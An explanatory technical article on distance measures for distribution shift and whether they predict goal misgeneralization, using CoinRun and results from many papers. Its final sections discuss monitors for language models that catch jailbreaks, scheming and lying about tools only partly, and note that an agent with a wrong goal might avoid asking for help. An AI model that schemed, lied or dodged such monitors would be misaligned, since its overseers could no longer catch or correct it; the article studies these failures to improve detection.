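A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. A *representation* is the list that a chosen layer produces for a given input. The CoinRun agent's network takes in thousands of pixel values and might condense them into a few hundred numbers, from which it calculates how strongly to favour each button. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so any two inputs have a distance between them.

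The evaluator first has to choose which network's representations to use. A separate network, such as a classifier trained on varied photographs, might detect a moved coin that the agent's own network misses. But it would also detect a moved cloud, and the evaluator couldn't tell from either result how the agent will act. The deployed model's own representations are more relevant to a claim about its behaviour because its output depends on them, but outside evaluators often lack access to the model's internals.

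The next choice is which layer to use. Early layers stay close to the raw input, while layers near the output keep mainly what affects the answer. Lee and colleagues, who in 2018 introduced the most widely used of these measures for neural networks, used both low and high layers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that researchers have since moved to using only the last layer before the output scores. Some evidence favors late layers. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) took representations from 13 depths of a 152-layer image classifier. Geometric properties of the early representations correlated little with the classifier's generalization error, and the correlation rose steeply only after layer 140.

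In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or part of a word), so the evaluator has to average the lists or compare them position by position.

### One new situation

The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the new representation to the closest one in the reference set. Evaluators often use the distance to a later neighbour instead, such as the tenth closest, so that a single odd training example can't make a strange situation look familiar. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the training data, but it treats differences in all directions as equally important.

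The *Mahalanobis distance* instead measures each step against how much the training data vary in that direction:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $z$ is the new representation and $\mu$ is the mean of the training representations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number in the representation varies in training and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's squared deviation from its mean by its variance, adds up the results and takes the square root.

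Suppose the agent's layer has only two numbers, which vary independently around a training mean of 0 with variances of 1 and 0.25. (These figures are invented.) The coin change produces the representation (0.2, 0.1) and the background change produces (2, 1.5). Then

$$D_{\rm coin}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{1}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.25}}=\sqrt{0.08}\approx0.28,\qquad D_{\rm background}=\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{1}+\frac{1.5^2}{0.25}}=\sqrt{13}\approx3.6.$$

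Many papers leave out the square root and would report 0.08 and 13, which doesn't affect the order.

Like the NCD, these values need a baseline. If the two numbers follow a normal distribution, about 96% of ordinary training frames lie farther from the mean than the frame with the moved coin, and only about 0.15% lie at least as far out as the desert. But in a layer with 1,000 numbers, an ordinary frame would lie about 32 from the mean, so a distance of 3.6 would be extremely small.

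Measuring distance from a single mean can also be misleading. If half the training levels are dark and half are bright, the mean lies between the two groups, where there are no levels. A frame of medium brightness would get a distance near 0, although its nearest neighbours are far away. For classifiers, the usual remedy is to compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then report the distance to the closest mean. A variant, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole training set from this result, to reduce the effect of variation that all classes share.

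### Why the moved coin looks familiar

The order is again wrong for a claim about goals. The agent could earn full reward in training without keeping track of the coin, so moving the coin may not change the numbers in a layer. If it doesn't, no formula that uses only those numbers can detect the move.

Image classifiers have the same limitation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because training didn't require the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen outside image gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

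Still, a small distance in the last layer helps predict what the agent will do. Only a simple fixed calculation lies between that layer and the action, so nearly identical numbers lead to nearly identical actions. A distance of 0.28 is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent will run right, as it did in training, but it is no evidence that its developers will still want it to.

The result reverses if the network does represent the coin's position. Suppose the layer has a third number for the coin's distance from the wall, with a variance of only 0.0001 in training, and the coin change moves it from 0 to 0.5. This deviation alone contributes $0.25/0.0001=2{,}500$ under the square root, so the coin change now has a distance of 50, compared with 3.6 for the desert. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore good at detecting when a regularity from training no longer holds, provided the network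 represents the feature that was regular.

A routine numerical precaution can remove that sensitivity. Estimates of very small variances are unreliable, so practitioners commonly add a small constant to every variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the coin change still ranks higher than the desert, at 5.0 against 3.6. With 0.1, the desert ranks higher, at 3.2 against 1.6. An evaluator who reports a Mahalanobis distance should also report this constant, because it can change which shift looks larger.

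Directions with little variance can also help detect outside images in real networks. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) removed directions from the representations of several vision models in order of variance and recalculated the distances. One model detected outside images best using mainly the directions with the least variance. Other models needed only a few of the directions with the most variance, or nearly all directions.

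### Tests on current vision models

Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 image classifiers that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They showed each classifier five collections of images from outside those classes. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed as familiar, then counted how many outside images passed too. On average, 42.5% of the outside images wrongly passed as familiar with the Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% with nearest neighbours.

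The averages hide large differences between models. On one collection, the Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of outside images with a classifier called SwinV2 and 31.3% with a vision transformer, even though SwinV2 classified ImageNet more accurately.

Müller and Hein traced the problem to the assumption that every class forms a normally distributed cloud of the same shape. In SwinV2, the lengths of the representations varied far more than this assumption allows. The detector treated images with short representations as familiar even when they weren't, and plain images, such as a solid black square, tend to have short representations. With one model, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests on simple artificial images. Dividing every representation by its length before calculating the distance eliminated these failures. It also cut SwinV2's misses from 58.2% to 31.3%, helped in all but three of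 the 44 models, and lowered the overall average to 34.9%.

This correction has replaced the 2018 formula as the stronger baseline, but Janiak and colleagues find that no single correction suits every model. They divide each representation by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so that $\beta=0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives Müller and Hein's version. The best $\beta$ depended on the model and the data. They propose choosing $\beta$ from training data alone, based on the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary and how steeply the variance within a class falls from one direction to the next. Across models, detection tended to be better when the product of these two quantities was lower.

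They also found that the choice of pretraining data and later fine-tuning could greatly change detection. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore recalibrate its detector, even if the deployment situations stay the same.

Other kinds of data can produce worse failures. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to altered recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The distance detected some alterations, such as shuffled channels, better than other methods that rely on a trained classifier. But it did consistently worse than guessing on recordings passed through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. The filtered recordings therefore tended to lie closer to the training data than ordinary ones did.

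Better formulas can't solve the whole problem, because the representations themselves don't fully distinguish outside images from ordinary ones. To estimate the size of this problem, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the representations of both kinds of image and measured its error. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it would have to see the outside images beforehand. On a difficult set of outside images, the oracle's error was still over 5% for the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. This estimate may be too high, because a curved boundary might separate more of the images than a linear classifier does.

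They found that irrelevant directions were a second source of error. Keeping only the directions most useful for a given outside collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one model, directions chosen for one collection worsened detection on two others. So, as with compression, the evaluator has to know in advance which difference matters.

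### Robots and language models

Researchers have also applied these measures to robot controllers. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitored two that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each run, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the last layer's activations and those from the fine-tuning data. They used a separate mean and covariance for each position in the planned sequence of movements and took the largest resulting distance.

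They tested this on six real tasks, running each controller about 80 times on each task. They scored the detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 if a detector can flag every failed run and no successful one. The distance scored 1.00 for one controller on a kitchen task but only 0.58 for the other on a task with cups. On a task with blocks, it scored 0.73 for the second controller, while a simple check of whether successive plans agreed scored 0.95. Seligmann and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure, and that some failures come from inconsistent plans in states that look ordinary.

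For language models, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, changed the reference set. They took 100 templates for word problems from each of three collections, covering school mathematics, finance and engineering, and generated 1,000 versions of each template with different names and numbers. For every template, the reference set consisted of up to 200 answers that the model had got right. They averaged the hidden numbers over each new answer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and measured how far the average lay from those of the correct answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, given as the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one:

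| Measure | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance between texts | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Perplexity is a form of log-loss per token, so the novelty score from language-model compression did slightly worse than guessing here. The edit distance only counts the words, numbers and symbols that differ between two texts, yet it performed almost as well as the Mahalanobis distance without access to the network. The method also needs the model's answer before producing a score. It measures distance from known successes, which is useful for spotting errors, but it can't show how far a problem lies from the model's training.

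The same distance may also mean different things in different parts of a language model's representation space. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, sorted 100,000 passages by how well a model predicted them and calculated the average distance between the final-layer representations in each group. Well-predicted passages were spread widely, while poorly predicted ones were packed together. The link grew stronger in deeper layers. This measures spread rather than distance from training, but it suggests that two poorly predicted passages may lie close together even when their content differs greatly.

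### Two whole sets

A claim about average performance calls for a comparison between the whole set of training representations and the whole set from deployment. The *maximum mean discrepancy* does this with a similarity function $k$, which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random points from one set, $y$ and $y'$ are random points from the other, and $\mathbb E$ is the average. The result is 0 if points are as similar across the sets as within them.

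*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) applies the measure inside language models that answer from supplied documents. It compares the representations of prompt tokens with those of response tokens and treats a large discrepancy as a sign that the model has made something up. It uses individual attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer, because detection was worse with whole layers. The reference set is the prompt, so again the result isn't a distance from training.

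The *Fréchet distance* summarizes each set by its mean and covariance. Its usual squared form is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is quick to calculate, but two sets with the same mean and covariance get a distance of 0 even if their shapes are quite different.

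The *Wasserstein distance*, which Boopathy and colleagues applied to inputs, also works on representations:

$$W_1(\alpha,\beta)=\inf_{\gamma}\int \lVert x-y\rVert\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

Each $\gamma$ is a plan for moving set $\alpha$ onto set $\beta$, and $\inf$ gives the smallest average distance that any plan moves the points. Suppose each change in the earlier example shifts all CoinRun representations equally. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.22 for the coin change and 2.5 for the background change, while the squared Fréchet distances are 0.05 and 6.25. If only one deployment level in 10,000 has a desert, the Wasserstein distance falls to at most 0.00025, so a small distance can hide rare situations.

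Even two samples from the same source have a Wasserstein distance above 0. Yu and colleagues use a known result that this distance shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the representations vary. If $d$ is 10, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many examples.

They tested the connection with performance on 10 vision models that classify ImageNet and 12 language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In both groups, lower intrinsic dimension went with smaller Wasserstein distances and higher accuracy. But they didn't have the models' training data, so they split each dataset into two samples and measured the distance between those. Their result concerns how well one sample represents another from the same source, and they didn't measure the distance between training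 and deployment. The distance between two samples of training data is therefore the natural baseline for an evaluator.

A comparison of whole sets can also miss what happens to individual examples. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained image generators on small subsets of a photograph collection for so long that they began to copy training images. Throughout training, the generated images were almost exactly as far from the training set as from a test set of unseen photographs, by both the Fréchet distance and a version of the Wasserstein distance. The training and test sets lie close together, so any third set must be about equally far from both. A nearest-neighbour check revealed the copying by counting generated images that closely resembled a particular training image.

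None of these set distances uses the correct answers. The *optimal-transport dataset distance* uses them as labels. When it compares two examples with different labels, it adds the Wasserstein distance between all the examples with one label and all those with the other. Labels therefore affect the result only through the examples they are attached to. If every frame calls for "right" in training and "up" in deployment, but the representations are identical, the distance is 0. The method also requires correct answers for the deployment situations, which evaluators often don't have.

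### The classifier test

A different approach is to see whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart. The evaluator takes equal numbers of training and deployment representations, labels each by its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the label. If it is wrong on a share $e$ of new examples, the estimated distance is

$$2(1-2e).$$

An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2, the maximum.

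The formula comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), in which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues study classifiers that learn from one source of data and must work on another. Each classifier in a class $H$ labels some share of each set "deployment", and they define the *$H$-divergence* as twice the largest gap between the two shares that any classifier in $H$ produces. A classifier with error $e$ on equal-sized sets produces a gap of $1-2e$. They point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so in practice the test uses a good one and may underestimate the divergence.

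In CoinRun, the test gives 0 for the coin change if the agent's representation leaves out the coin, and 2 for the background change if forests and deserts are always distinguishable. On raw pixels, a strong classifier could separate both changes from training perfectly, so both would score 2. The test measures how reliably two sets can be distinguished, but once they are fully separable it can't measure how far apart they are. Li, Lu and colleagues recently applied the same idea in the oracle they trained on DINOv2. The oracle shows what a network's representations could distinguish if someone already had examples of the new situations.

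### A bound on test error

The divergence matters because Ben-David and colleagues proved that a related quantity limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data. They consider tasks with two possible answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

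- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on the target data, here the deployment situations.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on the source data, here the training distribution.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T)$ is a divergence between two unlabelled samples, $U_S$ from training and $U_T$ from deployment. It is twice the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, in how often the two disagree. "Get the coin" and "run right" are such a pair.
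- The square root allows for chance in the samples, each of which has $m'$ examples. In this term $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any one classifier in $H$ can achieve on training and deployment together.

An evaluator can estimate every term except $\lambda$ without knowing the right answers in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be small in the cases they care about, such as a spam filter moved from one user to another, because people mostly agree about what counts as spam.

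The classifier test estimates the $H$-divergence, but this bound uses a divergence based on pairs of classifiers. The pair-based divergence is at least as large as the $H$-divergence whenever $H$ includes a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Putting the classifier test's 1.6 into the formula could therefore make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

The bound is also of little use for large models. With a VC dimension of only 100, samples of 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 1.8, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 5.2 million unlabelled examples from each side. A large value doesn't mean the model will fail, because the bound is an upper limit and the actual error may be far below it. The bound covers only the average error, so it doesn't limit the error in a particular situation.

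For claims about goals, $\lambda$ is the greatest difficulty. Suppose the evaluator looks only at frames where the agent must choose between running on and jumping to a ledge. Running on is always right in training, but in deployment the coin lies on the ledge, so jumping is always right. If the representation leaves out the coin, the two sets of frames can be represented identically, so their divergence is 0, and the agent's training error is also 0. But any classifier that uses this representation must give the same answers in both sets, so its two error rates add up to 1. Thus $\lambda$ is 1, and the bound allows the agent to be wrong every time in deployment.

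## Check whether the distance predicts failure

Distance measures based on compression, program comparison and internal representations can rank the same two changes to CoinRun in opposite orders. An evaluator can test which measure is worth using by changing the situation in graded steps and checking whether the model fails more often where the measured distance is larger.

### Building and scoring a series of shifts

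In CoinRun, the simplest series of shifts moves the coin farther and farther from the wall. Shah and colleagues modified the game so that they could set the range of coin positions in training and testing. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere, even though a coin in the middle of the level was at least 30% of the level's length from any training position. The original agent usually ignored a coin in the middle, which was 50% of the level's length from where the coin had been in training. Failure can therefore disappear well before the distance reaches zero, and a failure rate measured for one training run may not hold for another.

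The evaluator then has to decide what counts as failure. An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs past the coin both score zero, but only running past the coin suggests a wrong goal. If the two failures are counted together, a distance that predicts falling into pits may appear to predict wrong goals. To support a claim about goals, the evaluator needs to count separately the levels where the agent reaches the end without the coin.

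Suppose that an evaluator tests one distance measure on five coin positions, with these invented results:

| Coin's distance from the wall (share of level) | Rank by measured distance | Levels where the agent runs past the coin | Rank by failure | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 48% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 43% | 3 | 1 |
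| 80% | 5 | 61% | 5 | 0 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* compares the two orders. With $n$ shifts and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of shift $i$, and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8.$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Because it uses only ranks, it can compare measures in unrelated units, such as bytes and Mahalanobis distances. With only five shifts, a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence that a measure predicts failure. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a useless measure would score that high about once in fifteen tries.

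An evaluator with many test cases can sort them into bins by their distance from training and correlate each bin's average distance with the model's performance in it. *CaliPPer* (2026) does this for models that predict molecular binding. It also calculates a slope, the change in performance per unit of distance, because two models can have the same correlation while one deteriorates much faster with distance. Averaging within bins removes much of the noise, so a strong correlation across bins doesn't mean that the distance can predict an individual failure.

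The series also needs a zero point. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) sets one for a tumour classifier by first measuring the shift within data from the model's own site.

The next step is to compare the distance with simple baselines, such as the number of changed pixels, the length of the input, the time since the level began, or a random number. A complicated distance is worth using only if it predicts failure better than these do. In Mondorf and colleagues' tests, a simple edit distance nearly matched the Mahalanobis distance.

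Finally, the evaluator should hold out one whole kind of shift. Most distances have settings to choose, such as the layer, the compressor or the constant added to small variances. If the evaluator chooses them using levels with moved coins, the measure will probably work for moved coins. A fairer test is to choose the settings using changes to scenery, enemies and level length, then try the measure on coin positions. Holding out a random tenth of all the levels wouldn't be enough, because the evaluator would have chosen the settings using other levels with the same kind of change.

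### How well distances predict a loss of performance

Distances sometimes predict lost accuracy very well. *TabMF* (2026) describes a network that condenses a table of data into one representation. On nine prediction tasks, the distance between the representations of the original and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published drop in accuracy. The best competing method reached 0.850. With nine tasks, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.017, so the gap between the two methods equals about five such swaps. The paper does not rank the methods because it has so few observations.

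Larger experiments have produced weaker correlations. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests climate emulators, which are fast models trained to imitate slow climate simulations. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the growth in error was 0.59 for variables related to water and circulation and 0.31 for those related to temperature and moisture. For the September–November training group, it was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the other correlations were statistically significant. With 302 observations, however, even a correlation of 0.31 is highly significant, though it still ranks many shifts in the wrong order. An evaluator who checked only water and circulation would have greatly overestimated how well the distance predicts error elsewhere.

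A measure can also detect every shift without showing which ones do harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Three standard tests, including the maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier test, detected a shift in all eight tasks of a COVID-19 case study. But none of their scores had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the drop in how often the sets contained the right answer. The classifier test separated old data from new with over 99.9% accuracy in every task, so its eight scores were nearly the same.

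The evaluator may also have measured the wrong feature. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tests an agent trained by reinforcement learning to control traffic, and measures distance by comparing how traffic divides among the signal phases in training and in the test. With the number of vehicles fixed, throughput was lower when the distance was larger. With the division among phases fixed, throughput was highest near 4,000 vehicles, close to the training scenario, and fell with more or fewer vehicles. A distance based only on the phases can't detect this second drop. It was visible because the tests varied one factor at a time, whereas a single series that changed both would have mixed the two effects.

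### Seven million programs at known distances

Researchers rarely know how far a natural test case lies from everything in training. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen avoided this problem by generating every arithmetic program with up to six operations on a single variable. The operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. After removing duplicates and programs with too few valid outputs, they had about seven million. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read 1,000 input-output pairs and write a program that computes each output from its input. They counted a program as correct only if its output matched the target on every pair.

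They gave each program two positions, one for structure and one for behaviour. For structure, they cut the program's syntax tree into small pieces, counted the pieces and condensed the counts into 32 numbers. For behaviour, they ran the program on evenly spaced inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and condensed these into another 32 numbers. For each position, the distance between two programs is the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers. The two distances can differ greatly. In a separate analysis with similar measures, many pairs of programs were one small edit apart but computed quite different functions.

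To create a support shift, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each space and drew a boundary around the nearest 80% of programs. They trained models only on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on unseen programs from inside and outside. The share of problems solved was:

| Distance used to draw the boundary | Inside, one attempt | Outside, one attempt | Inside, ten attempts | Outside, ten attempts |
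|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

New behaviour did not hurt the models' performance, while new structure cut their first-attempt success by about 30%. Both distances are exact, and both correctly place the outside programs farther from training, but only the structural distance predicted more failures. A likely reason is that the models have to write out the structure, so they can produce an unfamiliar curve from familiar pieces of code much more easily than they can produce an unfamiliar arrangement of code.

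A second experiment tested density shifts. A model whose training examples were spread evenly over behaviours solved 30.5% of tests drawn in the same way but only about 10% of tests drawn in other ways. A model trained on a mixture that was diverse in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each test set. How much a density shift hurt performance therefore depended heavily on how varied the training data was.

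Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program lay from the closest training program. On out-of-distribution tests, the problems that the models solved lay closer to training, on average, than those they failed. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the models on the diverse mixture. These results compare averages and don't include a rank correlation, so they don't show how accurately the distance would predict a single failure. Program length, an obvious baseline, did not explain the results, because the models solved roughly the same proportion of short and long programs.

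Neither larger models nor more attempts closed the structural gap. In a stricter rerun, the researchers kept only the shortest program for each function, which removed other ways of writing the same function. The relative drop in success rose to more than 55%, but success was so rare in this rerun that the rate fell only from about 0.4% to 0.2%.

These models had at most eight layers and answered without intermediate reasoning. Current systems reason at length before they write code, so the 30% penalty may not apply to them. The failures also reflect a lack of competence rather than the pursuit of a different goal, and many of the wrong answers were close to the right curve. The experiment supports using a structural distance to predict whether a model can write a program, but it didn't test whether any distance predicts which goal a model pursues.

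### Asking for help when the coin moves

CoinRun allows a direct test of whether distance predicts goal misgeneralization. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. On each of 1,000 levels with moved coins, the first agent chose the action at each step unless some measure of unfamiliarity crossed a threshold, in which case the expert chose it. If the measure could detect the moved coin, the expert would step in before the first agent ran past it.

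The researchers first tried five scores based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the highest raw score that the network gave any action, before conversion into probabilities
- the probability of the action it actually took
- the raw score of the action it actually took
- the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions

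The thresholds came from each score's values on training levels, so setting them required no knowledge of the test. The scores were then compared at equal rates of asking the expert, since an agent that asks at every step would perform as well as the expert whichever score it used.

The agent earned more reward with any of the five scores than without help, with no significant difference between the scores. But it asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. Its uncertainty rose only once the level failed to end as usual. A late request is still useful in this game because reaching the wall does no damage, but it would come too late to prevent harm if the wrong goal were dangerous.

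The researchers therefore scored the observations themselves with a detector called Deep-SVDD. It trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, then scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. They applied it separately to the raw screen and to the agent's representation in the layer before its output. The detector did better than the uncertainty scores on the representation, but only barely on the screen.

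An agent that asked for help with the same fixed probability at every step did about as well as the detector and clearly better than all five uncertainty scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came early, while the expert could still steer toward the coin. The detector working from the representation also asked throughout the level, but they found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Without the random baseline, the improvement over playing alone would have looked like evidence that these measures detect the shift.

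### What the representation left out

To find out how much a better rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues then trained two comparison policies directly on levels with moved coins. Each policy decided at every step whether the ordinary agent or the expert should act. One policy received the screen, and the other received the ordinary agent's representation. Training such policies requires examples of the shift, so nobody could use them to detect an unforeseen one, but they show what information each input contains.

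Both policies earned far more than any of the detectors or calling the expert at random. The policy given the screen called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The policy given the representation called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay, and its calls did not appear to depend on the coin.

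The two detectors therefore probably failed for different reasons. The screen contained enough information to find the coin, since a policy learned to ask only when the coin was there. Deep-SVDD made little use of that information, perhaps because a coin covers few pixels and the scenery, ground and monsters vary much more. The agent's representation seems to have left out the coin, in which case changing the distance formula would not help.

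This evidence is indirect. A policy that learns from reward may ignore a faint trace of the coin if ledges are almost as good a guide, and the comparison covered only one layer. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer would be a more direct test. Earlier CoinRun experiments also gave conflicting results on whether agents respond to the coin at all.

### A timer that beat the detectors

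*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, February 2026) summarizes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which was then under submission and not public. Plaut had also worked on the 2024 experiment. In the follow-up, the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best: asking when the probability of the most likely action falls below a threshold, and asking with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of the situation. More sophisticated methods, including Deep-SVDD and an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

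Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works as a timer because the handover is permanent. If the probability is 1%, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked for help by then, while an agent still wandering after 300 steps has a 95% chance. The expert is therefore more likely to take over on levels that are going badly. Plaut describes the principle as asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

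The random baseline in the 2024 experiment was almost the same rule as the timer, except that control returned to the agent after each step, so the finding that random requests matched the best detector is closely related to the finding that a timer beat the detectors. But the threshold on the most likely action did worse than per-step random requests in 2024 and was one of the two best rules in 2026. The permanent handover in 2026 may explain the difference, since an agent that hesitates at the wall then needs to make only one request. A detector's apparent performance therefore depends partly on what happens after it raises an alarm.

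Plaut acknowledges that the timer succeeds only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. A useful detector would then have to recognize the moved coin in time, and elapsed time alone would help much less. He suspects that existing detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually test. He rates every method in the study as moderately successful at best.

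*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to call an expert across 19 environments, using more than 2,600 trained policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained on the test conditions.

Danesh and colleagues also had to choose between policies without access to the test conditions. They had a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent play the training levels, with the fully trained agent as its expert, and selected the policy that did best there. Their results indicate that this selection step was not what limited performance. But the method assumes that an agent in unfamiliar conditions resembles a poorly trained agent in familiar ones. An agent that runs skilfully past the coin doesn't fit that assumption, so a policy selected this way might detect clumsy play and still miss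 a wrong goal.

### Being cautious in unfamiliar situations

Plaut proposes more broadly to treat distribution shift as inevitable and train agents to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. A cautious agent might ask a person for help, do nothing, or switch to a fallback known to be safe. He argues that better training can't replace this, because some situations are ambiguous given everything the agent has learned. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on empty worktops, nothing in its training determines whether it may break a vase in its way.

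The proposal has some mathematical support. Plaut and his co-authors proved that an agent can eventually perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes *local generalization*, meaning that what the agent knows about one situation transfers to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. It also assumes that the agent can calculate similarity perfectly. A related proof replaces the mentor with a safe option to abstain. It requires the reward for acting to change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

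Whether local generalization holds depends on how similarity is measured. It fails in CoinRun if the agent compares screens pixel by pixel, because moving the coin changes the right action but hardly changes the screen. Plaut illustrates the same problem with X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place the two far apart. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors calculate similarity in a suitable space. The guarantees therefore assume that the problem of measuring distance has been solved.

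Caution can be useful even without a good detector. In a study that Plaut supervised, researchers told 12 language models that they could quit a task and listed the conditions that required quitting. Across 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The study had no comparison prompt that mentioned safety without offering a way to quit, so part of the gain may come just from mentioning safety.

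One objection is that an agent with a wrong goal would have a reason not to ask. Plaut accepts this. He wants to make asking part of training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its objective and has a reason to seek information about it. He says he doesn't intend the approach as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after deployment. The approach therefore depends on the training succeeding. The CoinRun agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin, even though it wasn't concealing anything.

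### Detectors that catch some unfamiliar failures

Monitors for language models have had partial success. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on ordinary safe and unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks, scheming and lying about software tools. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged only 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data.

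One such classifier caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 38.8% across the seven new kinds. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 44.8%, and also adding perplexity raised it to 45.7%. Within one family of models, a small classifier with a detector did at least as well as one twenty times its size without a detector.

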